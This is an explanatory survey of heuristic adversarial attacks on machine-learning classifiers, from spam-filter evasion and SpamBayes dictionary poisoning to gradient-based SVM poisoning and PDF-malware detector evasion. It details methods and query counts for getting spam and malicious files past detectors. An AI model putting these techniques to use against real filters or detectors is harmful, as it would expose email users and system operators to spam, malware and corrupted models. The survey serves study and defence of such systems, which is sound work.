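# Heuristic attacks in adversarial machine learning: approximate search checked by experiment

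## The attacker's problem, and why a guess can be enough

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models fail when somebody deliberately tries to make them fail, and of what can prevent it. Much of the field concerns one kind of attack. The attacker takes an input that a finished model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and changes it slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the attack an evasion attack. (In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns.)

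The attacker wants the smallest change that works, or the most damaging change of a permitted size. Finding such a change is an optimisation problem, and for most models of interest nobody can solve it exactly in reasonable time. Attackers therefore use what they know about the model to guess a promising change, then run the model on the result to check whether it works. Computer scientists call a method heuristic when it gives up the guarantee of a best answer in exchange for speed, so an attack of this kind is called a heuristic attack.

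### What the attacker changes, and by how much

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that record the brightness of each pixel. The model also has parameters, which are internal numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the model does on x when the correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99 percent and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss.

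The adjustment is called a perturbation, written δ. It is a list of numbers, one for each number in x, that the attacker adds to x. The perturbation needs a limit, because an attacker who could change anything could replace the stop sign with a yield sign, and a model that answered "yield" would be correct. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, require that the change preserve the true class, so a person should still see a stop sign. In malware detection, the altered file must instead still run and do its harm.

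For images, researchers usually turn this requirement into a limit on the size of δ, measured by a norm. For example, if a perturbation changes three pixels by (0.1, 0, −0.2), its ℓ0 "norm" is 2, the number of pixels that changed. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.3, the sum of the changes without their signs. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, about 0.22, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.2. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, lists these four as the typical choices. The largest size the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, ε. A budget of 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, lets the attacker change every pixel of an ordinary digital image by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps.

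Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and all the parameters, so can compute the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes as each input value changes slightly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot consider limited access the more realistic assumption in most cases, and describe how an attacker can work around it by training a substitute model, attacking the substitute, and relying on the adversarial examples also working on the real target. Greater access helps a great deal in making a good guess but much less in checking one, because anyone who can submit an input and read the answer can see whether the guess worked.

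### Two ways to state the problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the attacker's task as a search for the smallest change. In general form it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The attacker must find the smallest-norm perturbation that makes the model give a wrong label and still leaves a valid image of d numbers. Szegedy and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm and sought one particular wrong label, which makes the attack "targeted". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

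The alternative is to fix the budget and ask for the most damage. This is how Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here the attacker searches the perturbations within the budget for the one that raises the loss most. Cinà and colleagues call these fixed-budget attacks, and they call attacks that look for the smallest change minimum-norm attacks.

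The two problems are closely related. Knowing the size d* of the smallest successful change is enough to tell whether an adversarial example exists within any budget ε, since one exists exactly when d* ≤ ε. The largest-loss problem covers only one budget, and it uses the loss as an imperfect stand-in for the attacker's goal of causing an error. Suppose a model chooses among three labels. At one point it gives the correct label a probability of 40 percent and the others 30 percent each, so it answers correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At another point it gives the correct label 45 percent and one wrong label 55 percent, so it answers incorrectly with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker maximising the loss would choose the first point, even though the model is still correct there.

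Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use the smallest-change problem to distinguish exact attacks from heuristic ones. An attack is exact if it is guaranteed to find the smallest change or, where the question is only whether an adversarial example exists within ε, to find one whenever one exists. Every other attack is heuristic, even if it happens to find the best answer every time.

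### Hard to find, easy to check

An obvious exact method is to try every allowed image. Each handwritten digit image that Szegedy and colleagues used has 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay as it is or move one brightness step up or down, there are up to 3^784 images to try, a number with 375 digits. A practical exact attack must use some structure in the problem to skip nearly all of them.

A minimisation problem is convex when the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl and the permitted region has no gaps or dents, so that a straight line between two permitted points never leaves it. Walking downhill then leads to the bottom from any starting point. In a non-convex problem, the walk may end at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves although a better one may lie elsewhere. Neural networks generally give non-convex problems. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation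 hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label they wanted, and adjusting the weight. They noted that this procedure would have given the exact answer if the loss had been convex.

Non-convexity explains why the simplest method can go wrong, but it does not rule out a cleverer one. To study whether an efficient method exists, computer scientists use the classes P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares the difference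 to a Sudoku, which is painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than going through all groups of 300.

The friends problem is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete. As of early December 2026, no one knew whether such a method exists, and so whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe it does not.

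The attacker's question, whether the model errs on some input x′ within ε of x, fits this scheme because x′ itself proves a "yes". In the check Marro and Lombardi describe, the attacker computes the distance between x and x′ and compares it with ε, which takes time proportional to the number of pixels, then runs the model once on x′ to see whether the label has changed. The proof is also short, since x′ takes up the same number of bits as x. The question is therefore in NP, and Marro and Lombardi proved it NP-complete for a broad class of neural networks.

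The defender asks the opposite question, whether *no* adversarial example exists within ε. This question is in coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" answer has a short, checkable proof, in this case a single adversarial image. To confirm that a network is robust, the defender must show that no image within ε is adversarial, and nobody knows a form of short proof that would do this for every network.

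### An error does not have to be the best error

The exact problem is very hard, yet attacks succeed in practice. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot write that methods that follow the gradient reliably find inputs that cause misclassification, "presumably because" an input can do so without being an optimal solution. An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign does not need to find the faintest perturbation that would work.

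An error need not be optimal, by definition, but only trials can show whether a given model has enough non-optimal errors for a quick search to hit one. The early trials strongly favored the attacker. Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They also showed that the guess has to be informed. On handwritten digits, their perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the model still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

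A toy model with a single input number is small enough to show exactly what a guess finds and what it misses. Let the score for the correct class be

s(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.1) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.2)

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The model is right while s is positive and wrong once s falls to zero or below. The input is x = 0, where the score is 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8.

A white-box attacker computes the slope at 0, gets −2, and moves right to lower the score. In that direction the score falls steadily and reaches zero at x = 0.4. On the left, it rises to 1 at x = −0.1, stays flat until x = −0.2, and then drops by 10 per unit of distance, reaching zero at x = −0.3. The nearest error is therefore on the left, at a distance of 0.3, and following the slope at 0 takes the attacker away from it. Even this small problem is non-convex, because the errors lie in two separate stretches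 with correct answers between them.

What the attacker concludes depends on the budget.

| Budget ε | Where the slope leads | Lowest score within the budget | Result of the attack | The truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | x = 0.5, score −0.2 | −2, at x = −0.5 | success | an error exists |
| 0.35 | x = 0.35, score 0.1 | −0.5, at x = −0.35 | failure | an error exists |
| 0.25 | x = 0.25, score 0.3 | 0.3, at x = 0.25 | failure | no error exists |

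With ε = 0.5 the guess is poor by either standard. The first error it reaches is a third further away than the nearest one, and the lowest score it reaches is −0.2 when −2 was available. The attack still succeeds, because the model gets the input wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. With ε = 0.35 the same guess stops at the edge of the budget with the score still positive, so the model looks robust when it is not. With ε = 0.25 the attack fails again, but this time the model is robust. The attacker can't tell these two failures apart, because in both the search moved to the right until the budget ran out and found no error.

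The pattern holds for any heuristic attack that looks for a small change. The change it finds has size d_h, which can never be smaller than the true minimum d*. The attack succeeds when d_h ≤ ε and misleads only when d* ≤ ε < d_h. In the toy model, that means budgets from 0.3 up to, but not including, 0.4. Outside that range, the heuristic attack gives the same result as an exact one. But a person who has run only the heuristic attack knows d_h and not d*, so they cannot tell how wide the range is.

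Trying again from other starting points helps. With ε = 0.35, suppose the attacker picks a random starting point between −0.35 and 0.35 and follows the slope from there. Any start below −0.2 leads to an error, and about 21 percent of starts fall there. Between −0.2 and −0.1, s is flat, so the slope gives no direction to follow. The probability that ten independent tries all miss is about 9 percent. But this calculation requires knowing the shape of s. For a real network with many thousands of inputs, nobody knows in advance what share of starting points lead to an error, so the attacker can't calculate how likely a run of failures is.

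### What a failed attack leaves open

Engineers distinguish testing from verification. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A heuristic attack is a test. If it finds n inputs on which the model fails, then at least n such inputs exist, which is a lower bound on failures. Security needs an upper bound, some assurance that at most n exist, and failed attacks do not provide one, even in large numbers.

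An attack may fail because there is nothing to find, because the search stopped at a local optimum, as in the toy model, or because somebody programmed it incorrectly. Goodfellow and Papernot released CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, partly to deal with faulty implementations. They wrote that when a defence keeps high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is ...", which is more than their own argument supports. In a later, more careful article with McDaniel, they concluded only that the defence overcomes that standard implementation of the attack.

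Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count an input as robust if all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the result is an upper bound on the true figure, because stronger attacks may exist that nobody has discovered.

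Verification programs err in the opposite direction, by underestimating robustness. Many save time by working with a loose approximation of the network, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that they therefore fail to certify some robust inputs. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two kinds of method. Suppose that attacks break 40 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 45. The true robust accuracy is between 45 and 60 percent, and the remaining 15 images are undecided. A better attack or verifier would narrow the gap, and an exact method would close it.

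Even a proof of robustness applies only to the changes it covers. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a defender who proves that no adversarial example exists within a certain ℓ∞ distance of an image. The proof remains valid, but an attacker may then fool the model with a change that goes well beyond that distance and still lets a person clearly tell what the image shows. A successful attack is also limited in scope, since it shows only that one model fails on one input, but it needs no further argument to show that.

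For this reason, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on attacks against text models, treats a successful attack as evidence of vulnerability by itself. It recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure used, and not as evidence of robustness against every possible attacker. In the toy model, following the slope from 0 finds no error within 0.35, but the model is not robust within that distance.

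## 2004 to 2011: spam filters and the first substitutes for an optimal attack

Much of the early research on evasion concerned spam filters, which spammers were already attacking. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the standard filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. These filters were far simpler than neural networks, and for some of them researchers could compute the best possible attack and compare it with attacks that took less computation.

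### An attacker who knows the filter

Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes, then the usual method for filtering spam. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and turns the counts into a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. It adds up the weights for a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The excess is the gap, and the attacker has to close it as cheaply as possible:

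minimise Σ Wᵢzᵢ subject to Σ Gᵢzᵢ ≥ gap, with each zᵢ either 0 or 1

Here zᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes change i, Wᵢ is the cost of that change, and Gᵢ is how much that change lowers the total.

If the attacker wants to make as few changes as possible, it can take the most effective change first, then the next, until the gap closes. Computer scientists call this a greedy search, and here it gives the exact answer. It can fail when some changes count more than others. Suppose the gap is 10, the attacker wants to add as few letters as possible, and two words are available. A five-letter word lowers the total by 6, and a nine-letter word lowers it by 10. The short word lowers the total more per letter, so a greedy attacker adds it first, still has 4 to go, and must add the long word as well. The attacker ends up adding 14 letters, when the long word alone would have closed the gap with nine.

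The general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Dalvi and colleagues prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They get around the hardness by rounding the weights to whole steps. A program can then work out how to lower the total by one step, then by two, and so on, with the least loss to the attacker each time, reusing its earlier answers. Finer steps take longer but bring the result as close to the true optimum as the attacker wants.

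They tested the attack on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the attacker could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A filter rebuilt to expect exactly these attacks missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms.

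In this experiment, the attacker knew all the filter's weights, and the defender knew the attacker's costs and method when rebuilding the filter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice. The natural solution in game theory is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. Computing one is generally intractable here, so they let each side make only one move.

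### Paying at most k times the minimum

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker much less. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can send it any further message, and learns only whether that message gets through. The attacker also has an ideal spam message, xᵃ, the one that would sell best. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse some other message x is. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes:

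MAC = min a(x) over all x that the filter passes

This is the smallest-change problem of the previous section, with a cost in place of the norm. Where finding the minimum is intractable, Lowd and Meek ask only for a message that passes the filter and costs at most k times the minimum (k·MAC), for some fixed k. They also require the number of queries to grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

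Such a guarantee lets an attacker infer a lower bound on the smallest possible disguise from a poor result, which an ordinary heuristic attack does not. Suppose k is 2 and the attack finds no disguise of fewer than 20 words. The true minimum is then at least 10, so the filter is safe against any disguise of fewer than 10 words.

No method can offer the guarantee for every filter. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes only two of all possible messages. An attacker who knows the one that suits them less can find the better one only by luck or by trying nearly every message. Lowd and Meek therefore turned to linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

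When the features are continuous quantities, which the attacker can raise or lower by any amount, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the label flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit away, so that its distance from the boundary is known.
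3. From there, measure how far each other feature must move to flip the label. A short distance means a large weight.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

One feature is enough because the total is a sum. If changing one feature lowers the total by 2 per unit of cost and changing another lowers it by 1.5, the attacker does better to change only the first. The measurements are slightly off, but the attacker can make them precise enough that the final cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. (Here ε is the permitted excess over the minimum cost, not the perturbation budget.) With ε = 0.1, the final cost is at most 10 percent above the minimum.

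Real spam filters mostly record whether a word is present or absent, so an attacker can add or remove a word but cannot adjust its value gradually. With these Boolean features, it can be hard even to learn whether a word affects the filter's decision. An attacker could show that it does by finding a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word, one blocked and one passed. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete.

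Their proof uses subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of integers add up to exactly a target t. They turn the list into a filter by making each number the weight of one word and t the threshold, and they give one extra word a weight between 0 and 1. A sign witness for the extra word is a message that passes the filter without it and fails with it. Without the extra word, the message's total weight is a whole number no greater than t. Adding less than 1 can raise that total above t only if it was already exactly t, so the other words in a witness correspond to a subset that adds up to t, and conversely the words for any such subset form a witness.

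For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the extra word weighs 0.5. If t is 11, a message with the words weighing 3 and 8 scores exactly 11 and passes, and adding the extra word raises the score to 11.5, so the filter blocks it. If t is 12, no combination adds up to 12, and the extra word never changes a label. A fast way to find sign witnesses would therefore solve subset-sum quickly. Deciding whether a sign witness exists is also in NP, because two queries can check a proposed pair.

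But the attacker doesn't need to know what every word does. Lowd and Meek give a local search that works when every added or removed word counts equally. It starts from the legitimate message, treated as the ideal spam plus a list of changes, and shortens the list in two ways. It drops any unnecessary change, and it replaces any two changes with one new change if the message still passes the filter. It stops when neither move works, and the list is then at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

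The reason is easiest to see when the two lists share no changes. Suppose the shortest list has m changes and the search has stopped at a list of more than 2m. Together, the m changes close the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it or more. Set aside one change from the long list and group 2m of the others into m pairs. Since the search could not drop any single change, the pairs together fall short of closing the gap, so at least one pair contributes less than 1/m of it. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the shortest list would shorten the long list and still get the message through, so the search would not have stopped.

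The search can still stop too early. Suppose the gap is 10, two available changes would lower the total by 5 each, and the search has already found three changes that lower it by 3.5 each. Dropping one of the three gives a reduction of only 7, and swapping two of them for one of the larger changes gives 8.5. Neither closes the gap, so the search stops at three changes when two would be enough. This is a local optimum, as in the toy model, but here the attacker knows the limit on how much worse it can be than the best solution.

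Lowd and Meek tried the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights to predict the labels directly. They knew the weights, so they could compute the true minimum cost greedily and compare the attack's results with it. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median cost was 11 to 17 percent above the minimum, depending on the combination, and the worst was 50 percent above, well within the guaranteed limit of 100 percent above. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000.

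These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first sign witness, which made up 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent against maximum entropy. These runs failed because the experiment allowed changes only to words in the body of the email. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually avoid this problem by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

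### Lists of good words

A spammer sending millions of messages would rather have one list of useful words than run a separate search for each message. In the companion study *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past the same two kinds of filter. Some of their attackers had to guess words without querying the filter. Others could test each word by adding it to a message that the filter only just blocked and checking whether the message then passed.

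| How the attacker picks words | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Most frequent in ordinary English, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
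| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had been padding their mail this way for some time and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. It worked better to choose words by comparing their frequencies in public collections of English and in a public archive of spam, which roughly imitates how a naive Bayes filter sets its weights. Reuters news articles were the best source of English against naive Bayes, where the attack needed 112 words, but the worst against maximum entropy, where it needed 735. An attacker unable to query the filters could not have known this in advance.

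The lists lacked the kind of guarantee that the local search had. Lowd and Meek point out that the testing procedure can fail, for instance when its starting message is too far from the boundary for any single word to move it across. Their numbers for the guessed lists are estimates, extrapolated from the average weight of the words on each list.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 words from the best-words lists to each spam message cut the amount of spam blocked by 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as before. This shows that retraining makes an old list ineffective, but not how quickly a spammer could find a new one. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster.

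### Poisoning SpamBayes with a dictionary

Retraining gives an attacker another way to attack, because the filter learns from mail that the attacker has sent. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) discusses a claim by the email company Postini that when users correct a filter's mistakes on padded spam, the filter learns to treat innocent words as suspicious and starts to block legitimate mail.

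*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested a deliberate version of this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails that the victim's filter later trains on, always labeled as spam. The attacker can write anything in the body but cannot freely choose the headers. The aim is to make the filter so unreliable that the victim switches it off.

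SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving aside an adjustment for words with little data, the score is

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam training emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. To classify a message, the filter takes up to 150 of its most telling words and combines their scores into a message score, also between 0 and 1. Above 0.9 it labels the message spam, up to 0.15 legitimate, and in between "unsure".

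The attacker wants to choose the words of the attack email that give the next legitimate message the highest expected score. The attacker does not have to search through every possible set of words, for two reasons. First, adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word. Second, the message score never falls when a word score rises, which Nelson and colleagues state without printing the proof. Adding a word therefore never hurts the attack, so the optimal attack email contains every possible word. The toy model of the previous section lacked this property, so following its slope could mislead the attacker.

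The optimal attack is an email containing every possible word, which nobody can send because it would have to include every misspelling, name and string of characters. Nelson and colleagues call this attack infeasible and use two word lists instead. One is an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other holds the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. About 61,000 words appear on both lists.

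For the main experiment, Nelson and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the energy company Enron. They added growing numbers of attack emails, retrained the filter, and measured how much legitimate mail it misclassified. They also simulated the optimal attack, which is possible in an experiment because the researchers know which words the test messages contain. The simulated optimal attack soon caused the filter to send all legitimate mail to the spam folder. The Usenet list did less damage, and the dictionary did even less because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real emails. With 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that most users would by then gain nothing from keeping the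 filter.

The 101 attack emails have a large effect mainly because they change the scores of the many words that the filter has seen only a few times. In a training set with 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, a common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam ones has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.23, which still indicates legitimate mail. A rare word that appears in 10 legitimate emails and one spam email also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises its score to 0.91.

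The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack, because each attack email contains tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of the Usenet emails together held 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one email. Mason also noted that a similar attack had appeared in a technical report in 2004 and that no spammer seemed to have used it since.

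The proof covers only an email that contains every word. Part of the argument also applies to the word lists, since including any word that the victim's correspondents use can only help the attacker. How close a list comes to the optimum depends on how much of their vocabulary it covers, which only the experiment could show. Nelson and colleagues left for later work the question of which words an attacker should choose when limited to a few hundred.

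They did consider an attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and called this a focused attack. Only the words in that message matter, so the best attack email needs only those words. A real attacker has to guess them. The attack plainly still works, but how well is uncertain. With half the words guessed and 100 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, the 2008 paper reports that the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. In a doctoral thesis a month later, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) gives nearly 100 percent for what appears to be the same case.

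Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that, like the attacks, relies on experiment. Before accepting an email for training, it trains small filters with and without that email, and rejects the email if including it sharply lowers accuracy. In a preliminary trial, the defence caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against focused attacks because they target a message that has not yet arrived.

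### Searching without a map of the boundary

The attack on linear filters with continuous features reconstructed the filter by estimating every weight. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can find an attack just as close to optimal without reconstructing the filter, and against a wider range of classifiers. Their method requires only that one of the two classes, blocked or passed, forms a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as do detectors that flag only what falls outside a sphere of normal behavior.

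Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to minimize the total size of the changes, as measured by the ℓ1 norm. The messages within a total change of C from the ideal one form a diamond with two corners for each feature, one where only that feature is raised by C and one where only that feature is lowered by C. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, because the blocked set is convex, so the attacker needs a total change greater than C. If any corner passes, the attacker has a successful message with a total change of C. The attacker can therefore find out whether C is enough with 2D queries, where D is the number of features, and then try a larger or smaller diamond.

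Suppose there are 1,000 features and the attacker initially knows only that the minimum lies between two values that differ by a factor of 1,000. Seven rounds, which take at most 14,000 queries in total, locate the minimum to within 10 percent. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that no method can succeed with fewer queries than there are features.

The toy model fits this scheme because it answers correctly on a single interval, from −0.3 to 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.35 who tests both ends of the allowed range, −0.35 and 0.35, instead of following the slope, finds the error at −0.35.

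Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the work, that reconstructing a general convex boundary takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. An attacker needs far fewer queries because they only have to find one good message and can leave most of the boundary unexplored.

The search is harder when the passing set is the convex one, because the diamond may then touch it in the middle of a face, where checking the corners would miss it. Nelson and colleagues use a method based on random sampling, which succeeds with high probability and needs a polynomial number of queries, on the order of D⁵. For 1,000 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries, more than anyone could send to a mail server.

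These results are proofs, and the 2010 paper reports no trial on a working filter. The proofs assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values and that the filter does not change between queries. But a spammer has to write an actual email with the required features, which Nelson and colleagues describe as generally difficult. The dictionary attack had a convincing trial on real software but no bound on how far it fell short of an optimal attack. Of the methods from these years that needed little computation, the local search for Boolean features had both a guarantee and a test on real data.

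Each guarantee also required the filter to have a simple structure, either a plain sum of weights or a convex class. In *Classifier Evasion* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues asked how far these results could extend. They expected no general method for classes with many local minima. For classes made of several separate pieces, a guarantee seemed impossible unless the attacker could exploit the structure of the particular classifier, because every query could miss a piece that lay arbitrarily close to the starting point. Neural networks generally lack a convex class, and later hardness proofs confirmed the difficulty for them.

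## 2012 to 2018: attacks that follow the gradient

From 2012 on, researchers attacked classifiers that lack the simple structure that the guarantees for spam filters depended on. They mostly followed the gradient, which exists for any model whose output varies smoothly with its input. An attacker can follow it uphill or downhill without knowing anything else about the model's shape, but this seldom comes with a guarantee. The attacks of these years differ mainly in what else researchers gave up, such as speed or closeness to the original input.

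### Poisoning a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used the gradient to corrupt training data. Training a support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary between two classes, keeping every training point at least a fixed margin away where possible. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, the points that are not well clear of this margin. A function called a kernel lets the boundary curve.

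The attacker adds one labelled point, x_c, to the training data and wants the resulting SVM to do as badly as possible:

maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·g(xₖ)) over x_c, where g is the SVM trained with x_c included

The sum runs over validation examples that the attacker has collected. The correct label yₖ is +1 or −1, and the sign of the score g(xₖ) gives the predicted label. An example that scores 2 on the correct side adds nothing to the sum. One that scores 0.5 on the correct side adds 0.5, and one that scores 1 on the wrong side adds 2.

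This problem is nested, because the attacker chooses a point, the victim then solves another optimisation problem to train the SVM, and only the result of that training shows how good the choice was. The attackers of SpamBayes could ignore this because adding a word never hurt their attack. Here the damage is a non-convex function of the position of x_c, and measuring it at any one position takes a training run. Biggio and colleagues could measure it across the whole area in a two-dimensional example, but doing the same for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels is infeasible.

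The attack uses gradient ascent to move a mislabeled training point, x_c, so that the SVM's total loss increases. A trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating them shows how the boundary shifts when x_c moves slightly, which gives the slope of the loss. The attacker creates x_c by copying a point from one class and flipping its label. They then move it a short way in the direction that increases the loss, update the SVM, and repeat until the gains become negligible. Each move has to be short because the equations hold only while no training point crosses the margin. If x_c ends up well clear of the margin, it stops affecting the boundary and the search halts.

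In the two-dimensional example, the gradient ascent ended at a local maximum that the researchers call "reasonably good". When the boundary could curve, this maximum was also the point of highest classification error in the area. They then trained SVMs on 100 images of digits to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the test error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, far more than a randomly flipped label did.

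These runs were illustrative, and their results varied widely. With 784 pixels, there were too many dimensions to measure the whole surface, so the experiment shows that the attack can do large damage but not how much more a perfect attacker could do. The researchers added several points by optimising them one at a time, which they acknowledged was not optimal. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, or has a similar sample, and controls the label of the added point. The assumption about labels doesn't hold for a spammer, who can send any message but can't decide how the recipient labels it.

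### Hiding a malicious PDF

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from 2013 that they later reposted, applied the same approach to evasion. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files. It gives each file x a score g(x), which is positive for files it considers malicious, and the attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰:

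minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The detector counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a PDF file. Attackers can easily add objects, and with them keywords, but removing an object may corrupt the file, so the attack only increases the counts. It can add at most d_max keywords. Within that limit, the attacker pushes the detector's score as low as possible, because a defender could easily move the threshold to catch a file that only just passes. At each step the attack follows the gradient downhill, and if it leaves the permitted region, it returns to the region's edge.

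Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack added the same keyword each time, the one with the most favorable weight. This is the best possible attack on a linear detector when every addition counts equally, for the reason Lowd and Meek had given for continuous features.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues explain that a network's score can be nearly flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. They then added a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, which gives the search a direction even where the score is flat. The same networks became clearly easier to evade, so their apparent robustness was due to a weakness of the first attack. The extra term also makes the search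 path less direct, and against linear SVMs this lowered the success rate within a given number of additions.

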